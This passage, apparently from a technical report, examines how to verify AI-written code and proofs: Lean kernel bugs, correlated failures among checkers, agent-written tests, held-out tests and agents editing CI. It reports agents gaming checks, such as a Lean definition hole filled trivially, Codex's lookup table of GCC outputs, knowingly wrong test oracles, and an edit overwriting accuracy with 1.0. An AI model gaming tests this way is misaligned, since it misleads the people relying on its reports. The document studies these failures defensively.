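Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the summer's fixes up to 10 August. It marks two of the bugs, including the Collatz one, as soundness bugs that affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel.

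The search continued, and a patch on 21 August fixed three further ways to prove `False`, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

| Fault in the official kernel | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | It caught both exploits |
| The kernel treated some malformed expressions as ordinary data instead of rejecting them | It accepted the false proof too |
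| A counter used in managing memory could overflow | The fault did not affect it |

The overflow came from Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and not from Lean's logic. An attack needed a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same patch made Lean require a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases. The runtime and GMP are both part of the trusted computing base, though neither appears in the kernel's rules.

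Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems, such as HOL Light, start from a few basic principles and derive data types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Lean handles such types inside the kernel, where the Collatz bug was. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough for complete analysis supports Paulson's argument.

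Paulson also doubts the value of second checkers. As of 30 July, Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and compared storing proofs for them to towing a spare car that also fails to start. The bugs that Selsam found are some evidence against this view, since nanoda rejected most of the false proofs that exploited them. But people constructed those proofs while looking for bugs, and one still passed both checkers.

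Like Lean, the proof assistant Rocq is affected. A search with Claude in 2026 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. Paulson attributes some of Rocq's soundness bugs to kernel code for pattern matching and recursive functions, which HOL Light and Isabelle keep outside the kernel.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded to the bugs partly by adding more checks. Their public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and a collection called the Kernel Arena holds 36 checkers, along with tests based on past exploits. Since October 2026, the command `lake check --paranoid` has run a project's proofs through the official kernel and four others.

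Joachim Breitner wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof. The first attempt, begun on 30 July, justified each step with a small proof in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

Breitner then had Claude write con-leche, along with a single proof that covers the whole checker. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which every accepted statement is true. `False` has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it unless set theory itself is contradictory. This rules out programming mistakes like the ones from that summer. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might have a flaw. The proof does not slow con-leche down. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026)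 reports that con-leche needed about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib.

The proof covers only con-leche's source code, so the compiler and runtime still have to be correct. This is a milder form of Thompson's problem, since the likely danger is an accidental bug. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool then proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to share a bug with Lean's, so running both versions covers most of this risk. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular, but this matters only if the kernel accepted a false proof of con-leche's soundness.

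Size is a harder limit for now. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and some proposed mathematics libraries would have more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of exporting and rechecking everything does not scale that far.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Xena gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

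That slip doesn't undermine the check, because nobody can prove the false version. But if someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, such as n being both at least 3 and below 3, the statement becomes trivially true and an agent can pass with a one-line proof.

Short statements are easy to review unless they depend on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and AI generated the library that contains them. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the crucial ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it used only definitions that experts had already reviewed.

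Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

Definition holes give the agent part of the statement to write. Some challenges need them, for instance when nobody knows whether a conjecture is true and the agent has to say which. Adapted slightly from Comparator's documentation, such a challenge might read:

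```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The author wants the agent to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. An agent can instead define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`. It then only has to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which takes one step. Comparator accepts the solution because the name and type of `Answer` match the challenge, the proof uses no forbidden axiom, and the kernel finds no error.

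Other holes are harmless. If a challenge asks for a number called `large` and a proof that it exceeds 37, then 38 is a good answer, because the theorem states everything the author wanted. Comparator cannot distinguish harmless holes from harmful ones, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every solution that fills a hole. For a true-or-false question, the author can avoid the hole by writing two ordinary challenges, one stating the conjecture and the other its negation, and accepting a proof of either.

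## How independent the independent checkers are

Second compilers, groups of rebuilders and sets of proof kernels all depend on the assumption that whatever gets past one checker will not get past the others. But Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and rebuilders can share a compromised compiler. The assumption is even weaker for AI models that write tests or review code, because different models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

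### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose a pipeline accepts a change only if n checkers all pass it, and each checker misses a bad change with probability p. If the checkers fail independently, they all miss it with probability pⁿ. Three independent checkers that each miss 5% of bad changes would let through one bad change in 8,000.

Now suppose something that the checkers share, such as a faulty library or a misreading of the task, makes them all fail at once with probability c. The rest of the time they fail independently, so the chance that all of them miss a bad change becomes:

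c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The table uses p = 0.05.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0100 |

With the shared cause, three checkers miss about one bad change in 99. Adding a fourth or fifth barely helps, because the miss rate can't fall below c however many checkers there are. Two checkers with c = 0.001 would miss about one in 286, so reducing what the checkers share helps more than adding checkers.

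Checkers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose three separately built checkers always catch the easiest 90% of bad changes, and each independently misses half of the remaining 10%. Each one misses 5% overall, as before. All three miss the same bad change in 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25% of cases, a hundred times the rate for checkers whose misses are independent across all bad changes.

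### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

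Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared 241 output values with a well-tested reference program's.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The common faults examined first all appeared in versions from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them.

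Some programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and in another case programmers checked for only one of these. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

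Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, who blamed the results on a casual development process and inadequate testing. The critics' own experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had published no test of independence for their experiment. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, did test for independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

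Neither side's evidence shows that separate versions are useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a group of three with majority voting failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Three versions were therefore much more reliable than one, but anyone relying on the independence formula would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40.

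In another objection, Mark Joseph argued that a group of versions gives a wrong result only if most of them produce the same wrong output, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Joseph's objection applies better to build pipelines than to aircraft or missiles, because a pipeline can safely stop and ask a person. This favours checks with detailed outputs, since two faulty compilers will rarely produce the same wrong file by accident, whereas two reviewers who can only answer "pass" or "fail" will always agree if both are wrong about a bad change.

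### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed in the main run. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

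Much of the overlap came from a single misunderstanding. One condition was whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

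Majority voting in groups of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very poor program accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

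A larger study suggests that using different models helps more than changing the prompt or the programming language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest problems in five languages. Among programs that passed a few basic tests, an average of 88% were fully correct. Voting among five programs raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second check would be most useful.

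### Shared mistakes outside programming

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Errors in the answer key could account for part of this, since accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

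The overlap can make a panel of models worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them. A pipeline that needs to catch bad changes would therefore do better to investigate a lone objection than to let the majority overrule it. This would cause more false alarms. If each of five reviewers independently rejects 2% of good changes, nearly 10% of good changes will draw at least one objection.

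Forecasts give a similar result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

### One model in every role

Suppose a task asks for the number of days from 1 March to 5 March, and the customer wants both dates included. A model treats this as a subtraction and writes code that returns 4. It then writes a test that expects 4, a second implementation that also returns 4, and a review that approves the change. All four agree because they come from the same misreading. The same weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, were used to produce all of them. If the work takes place in one conversation, each later step also has the model's earlier output as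 input.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of that shared conversation. They collected faulty programs from five models and asked the same models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation, where the model saw only the task description, caught 25%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor writing more tests removed the disadvantage of seeing the code. The tests often exercised the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong result. Starting a new conversation is an easy improvement, but three quarters of these faults still escaped, partly because the researchers had chosen ones that were hard to detect.

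Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs satisfied particular unit tests, then compared the answers with the real test results. Eight of the 12 were clearly more likely to pass a failing program if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 made this error at 20 times the rate on its own programs as on those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so these errors were rare but fell mostly on its own work. In a separate test on following instructions, a panel of judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate the bias.

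This can happen even when a model does not recognise its own work. A model that misunderstood the problem when writing the program may well misunderstand it again when judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, supports this explanation. In that study, hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

### Why a model cannot be tested like a compiler

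Double-compiling tests a compiler against source code that people can read, but a language model has no such source. Its weights come from running a training program on a huge collection of text, and reading the program or the text would not show how the model will judge a code change.

Ordinary tests can miss a hidden change in a model, as they can in a compiler. If someone trained a reviewer model to approve any code that contained a certain phrase, it would behave normally until the phrase appeared.

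Repeating the training is also difficult, because two runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. The resulting tiny differences carry over into every later step.

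*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that fixed random seeds and suitable settings can make training repeatable on one platform, but generally not across different GPU designs or software versions. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). An outside checker would still need either the same equipment or a way to imitate it. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents software that exactly reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on ordinary processors, if the checker knows which GPU did the original work.

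### Verifiable training

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn built a small language model whose training outsiders can check step by step. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, and calculated each random number from its position in the run. An auditor can replay any one of the 80,957 steps on a single ordinary machine and compare the result with a published hash. One machine could not feasibly replay them all, so the researchers plan for many auditors to check different steps.

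This made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software. The published audit covers the model's main training on general text, but models that review code usually go through further training stages. The calculations also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library, so a fault in it could affect every auditor who uses it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster method. At every training step, the system adds a short fingerprint of the weights to a signed record, and it replays a random 1% of steps to check them. Training took at most 19% longer for models with up to two billion weights.

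Replaying a random 1% of training steps is much more likely to catch sustained cheating than a single altered step. If a trainer falsifies k steps, the chance that the system replays none of them is 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one step and about 5% for 300. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the trainer alters as much data as earlier research found was enough to plant harmful behaviour. Their fast version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify a disguised recording program running on the trainer's own machine. A cryptographic proof could replace that assumption, but it would be slower.

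Both methods can show that a model's weights came from the declared data and procedure, but not whether that data and procedure are good. A match in double-compiling likewise doesn't show whether the source code is good. Nobody can read the 400 billion tokens of text Open-1B was trained on and predict how the model will judge a particular change.

### Reducing what checkers share

Since a team cannot inspect a model in this way, it should not let all its checks depend on a single model. Adding a different kind of check is usually better than adding another copy of the same model. For example, running a program on hidden inputs and checking a formal proof do not depend on a language model's opinion of the code. Each remedy below removes one shared cause of error and leaves others in place.

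| Shared cause | What reduces it | What the checkers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same misreading of the task | Someone who has not seen the code writes the tests | An ambiguous specification |
| The same model weights | Another kind of check, or a model from another company | Similar training data |
| Files or accounts that the agent can change | Separate accounts, keys and machines | The same cloud provider |
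| The same compiler or library | A second toolchain with a separate history | The same source code |
| The same administrators | A rebuilder at another organisation | The same rebuilding software |

Using another organisation protects against a dishonest administrator or a stolen password, but it does little about shared misconceptions. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written at two different universities had faults in common. Access rights need separate attention, because if the agent can edit the settings of all five reviewers, c includes the chance that it does so, however different the reviewers are.

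A team that uses several models can choose the ones that fail together least often. Nogueira and colleagues scored this overlap in failures for pairs of models, with zero meaning independence. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while one pair of weaker models scored 2.40.

A team can measure how often its own checkers all miss the same fault by planting known faults and counting how many get past every checker. If none of 300 planted faults gets past them all, the true rate is probably below 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Confirming the one-in-8,000 figure for three independent checkers would take about 24,000 planted faults with no joint misses, and the faults would have to resemble those that agents produce. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes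 that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

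## Tests and specifications written by the agent

A rebuilt program must match the published file bit for bit, but most software has no such exact standard for its behaviour. To test a function that calculates delivery charges, somebody has to decide the right charge for each order. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, and Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, considers it a major bottleneck in automated testing. Increasingly, coding agents themselves write the test oracle, which supplies the right answers.

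When an agent edits a test that someone else wrote, a pipeline can detect the edit or restore the old file. But when an agent writes the first test for a new function, there is no earlier version to restore. The agent needs permission to add the file, and a rule about accounts and folders cannot block weak or wrong tests while allowing correct ones. Locking the file afterwards only preserves what the agent wrote. In the formula v = V(x; e), where v is the verdict, the new test is part of both x, the submission, and e, everything else that determines the verdict.

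### A wrong answer recorded as the right one

Suppose a shop shows each product's average rating as a whole number of stars, and the owner wants halves rounded up. An agent writes this function:

```
def stars(total, count):
    return round(total / count)
```

Python's `round` takes a half to the nearest even number, so 3.5 becomes 4 but 2.5 becomes 2, where the owner expects 3. The agent runs the function on two ratings that add up to 5, gets 2, and records that as the expected answer:

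```
assert stars(5, 2) == 2
```

The function passes even in a perfectly isolated pipeline, where a fresh machine runs it and a separate grader compares the returned value with 2, because the code and the expected answer contain the same mistake. If the agent also writes the specification, the agent may state there that halves round to the nearest even number, so that the code, test and specification all agree. Similarly, an agent that fills a definition hole in a Lean challenge can make the theorem easy to prove.

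A test written for faulty code can pass only while the fault remains. If someone later corrects the code, the test fails and the correction looks like the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such tests fault-enforcing. They planted faults in 145 pull requests from three large Python projects, kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version. Existing test-generation tools would have discarded those tests, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

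These rates apply to code known to be faulty, so the share of wrong tests should be lower in ordinary work. But wrong tests tend to last. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues studied.

An agent may recognise a fault in the code and still write a test that expects it. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 runs in which OpenAI's Codex wrote tests for existing projects, and 75 of them (11.1%) kept a faulty oracle, meaning a wrong expected result. In one run, the agent noted that a geometry library gave a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². Its finished test still required 8π for a circle of radius 2, whose correct area is 4π. The instructions had forbidden changes to the library and required every test to pass, so the agent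 could not have included a correct test of the area. Teams can avoid this by giving agents a way to report a suspected fault.

### How often agents supply the tests

*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that five agents made to popular GitHub projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, partly because the mix of agents changed. All of January's pull requests came from Devin, whose rate stayed at roughly a third. By July, more than two thirds came from Codex, and 58% of those included tests. The study identified test files by name and did not assess their quality.

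*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Overall, those with detectable agent involvement changed tests about as often as those without (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same project, and adjusting for the size of the change, pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often and modified or deleted existing ones less often. Rules that protect existing test files therefore miss much of the testing work that agents do.

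The tests an agent writes matter because a project's existing tests often don't run the code the agent changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that existing tests ran only 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python.

### Held-out tests

Someone other than the agent must write held-out tests and keep them where the agent cannot read them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what such tests reveal about large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON reader to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines.

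Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. The measure is:

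gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two rates that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21) because length is only a rough guide to how many features must work together. Even the most capable models had some gap.

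In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through the machine's copy of GCC and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

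Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits, although they call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. Showing agents tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

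Held-out tests lose their value if the agent keeps receiving their results. Suppose a hidden test set has n yes-or-no questions and the grader reports how many answers are right. By changing one answer at a time, an agent can work out all of them in at most n + 1 submissions. Reporting only an overall pass or fail reveals less, but repeated attempts still help. If each faulty program has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is:

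1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This happens even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. Once an agent can optimise against the hidden score, it works much like a visible one, and longer optimisation can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment on speeding up code for graphics processors, Zhao and colleagues found that agents improved a visible measure more often than they improved performance in realistic use. The gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. A team should therefore limit graded submissions and keep a final set of tests that it uses only once.

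### Tests that someone else writes first

The shop's owner could write `assert stars(5, 2) == 3` before the agent starts, so that the agent's misreading cannot influence the expected answer. A separate model can also help if it works from the requirements alone, since Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model's tests catch fewer faults when the model has already seen the faulty code. Ma had five models write oracles from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library. The oracles matched the requirements more closely than the program under test, though ten bugs are too few to show how reliable the method is.

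This remedy needs someone who knows what the customer wants, and a way to call the program that is agreed before the program exists. It fails when the requirement is ambiguous. If the owner asks only for "the nearest whole star", both 2 and 3 are defensible for an average of 2.5, and whoever writes the test has to guess. People also write wrong tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes training tasks taken from GitHub whose tests required typing errors as the correct output.

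### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing + with −, and runs the tests again. If any test now fails, the tests have "killed" the changed version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Pasternak and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The table gives the average mutation scores.

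| Author of the tests | Under 1,000 lines | 1,000–5,000 lines | 5,000–10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 82% | 75% |
| Cursor | 85% | 79% | 65% |
| Codex | 84% | 73% | 55% |
| People | 67% | 62% | 57% |

The agents' lead shrank as projects grew, and on the largest ones Codex scored slightly below people. A high score is also weak evidence that the expected answers are right. If the tool changes `/` to `*` in the rating function, `stars(5, 2)` returns 10 and the agent's wrong test fails, which kills the mutant. The same test would also fail on the corrected function. Mutation testing can therefore expose weak tests, but it needs a correct program or another oracle to expose wrong ones. The agent must also not control which faults the tool plants or how it counts the results.

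Some mutants behave exactly like the original code. In `x if x > 0 else 0`, replacing `>` with `>=` changes nothing, because both versions return 0 when x is 0. No procedure can identify every such mutant, so a team may be unable to tell whether a surviving mutant reveals a weak test. Deciding which surviving mutants to ignore therefore takes judgement, and an agent allowed to make that decision could excuse its own tests.

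### Comparison with a trusted program

Sometimes an existing program can supply the answers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from early 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build a working Linux kernel. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the environment around the agents, because the verifier had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

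The kernel posed a particular difficulty. When it failed to work, the failure did not show which of its many files the new compiler had mistranslated, and all the agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini used GCC as the outside oracle:

1. The test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's share of the files.
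3. If the kernel failed, the test program recompiled some of that share with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

Each agent could then work on a different fault. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini had to add a search for such pairs.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but randomly generated C programs exposed faults that those suites had missed. The compiler researcher Regehr (2026) used two tools to generate such programs. YARPGen predicts what each program should print. With Csmith, a tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares how the results behave. In an early trial by others, the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr had Codex fix 11 bugs, after which about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no more.

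This result was better than *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) had suggested. Lattner, a veteran compiler engineer, had concluded from the design that the compiler was built to pass tests and would not generalise well beyond them. Regehr's repairs suggest that the compiler was fairly close to correct on ordinary valid programs. It did worse on invalid ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on their own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the gap came from programs it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. GCC rejects such programs and could have served as the oracle, but the main test suite used in development contained only valid programs.

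Most new software has no trusted equivalent to compare it with, and a reference program can itself be wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, which generates random C programs, and reported that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a random generator can stop finding bugs even though some remain in parts of the compiler it never exercises.

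Direct comparison with a reference solution can also fail good work, because the reference contains arbitrary choices that the task never required. Yao and colleagues therefore write each test from the task's requirements and use the reference only to confirm the expected answer. The agent should not have access to the reference while it works, because it could copy the answers, as Codex did with GCC for its lookup table.

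### Properties that must hold for every input

A property is a rule that every correct result must satisfy, so a team can use it to test a program without knowing each answer in advance. In the rating example, adding one star to every rating should raise the rounded average by exactly one. When two ratings add up to 5, the faulty function returns 2. With the extra stars, they add up to 7 and the function returns 4. The result has risen by two, which breaks the rule and reveals the fault. A tool can try thousands of such inputs.

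However, a function that always rounded halves down would return 2 and then 3, which satisfies the property but isn't what the owner wanted. A program can also satisfy a single property and still be useless. In a task that Yao and colleagues audited, the tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. A submission by Gemini 3.1 Pro cut off the end of the file when it was too long, which made it small enough but unreadable. Testing a second property, that decompressing the file restores the original data, would have caught this.

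*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) recommends combining requirements that pull against each other. For a component that predicts the possible values in a program, one tool checked that the predictions were never wrong and another checked how precise they were. The first tool alone would accept uninformative predictions, and the second alone would accept precise but wrong ones. With both tools, Codex produced better components than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler.

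Someone other than the agent should choose or review the properties, because an agent that misunderstands the task may choose ones that its faulty code satisfies. A few general properties are quicker to review than hundreds of expected answers. Random testing covers only a sample of inputs, unlike a formal proof. Some qualities are also hard to express as properties. Regehr knows of no good automatic oracle for a program's architecture, and automated tests can miss security faults such as the misuse of a cryptographic library. People still have to examine these parts of an agent's work.

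## Agents that maintain the pipeline itself

A pipeline needs maintenance like any other software. Someone has to add a job when the project gains a new component, update the compiler, and split up a test suite that has become too slow. Coding agents already do some of this work. Path rules can block changes to pipeline files, but a team can't rely on them when it has asked an agent to make those changes. The team needs a way to accept a new version of a check without letting the agent decide whether it is good enough.

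### What happens to agents' CI changes

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that five coding agents made to GitHub projects. About one in 14 (2,383) changed a CI configuration file. Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that did and 71.80% of the rest. CI runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed CI files and 74.87% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

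| Agent | Merged: CI changed | Merged: CI unchanged | Runs succeeded: CI changed | Runs succeeded: CI unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |

For three of the five agents, maintainers merged CI changes more often than other changes. The lower overall merge rate for CI changes therefore reflects which agents made them more than a general reluctance to accept them.

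Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. The build figures are weak evidence for this, because the altered pipeline may itself be reporting the success. An agent can produce a successful run by either fixing the program or deleting the failing test step. Running the old workflow on the new code would distinguish the two cases.

The success rate also depends heavily on which runs a study includes. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but kept only runs that the agents' own pull requests triggered and that ended in success or failure. It found a 94% success rate for Codex, from just 180 runs, where Ghaleb found 64%.

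Many of these changes get little human attention. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests in which agents changed both the program and its infrastructure, usually CI configuration. In the two datasets they compared, 43.1% and 56.2% of these merged without a review or comment from anyone but the pull request's author. They call this a "circular verification failure" because the pull request alters the workflow that is supposed to check it. Some of the people who merged these changes may have read them without commenting.

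### Agents that rewrite their own scoring software

A self-improving agent repeatedly revises its harness (the software that runs the underlying model), scores the results and decides which version to keep. Wang and colleagues, who described the two-line edit that overwrote a measured accuracy with 1.0, audited published runs of such systems. They distinguish five roles in which tampering can occur. The examples below illustrate what that tampering could look like.

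| Role | What the software does | Example of tampering |
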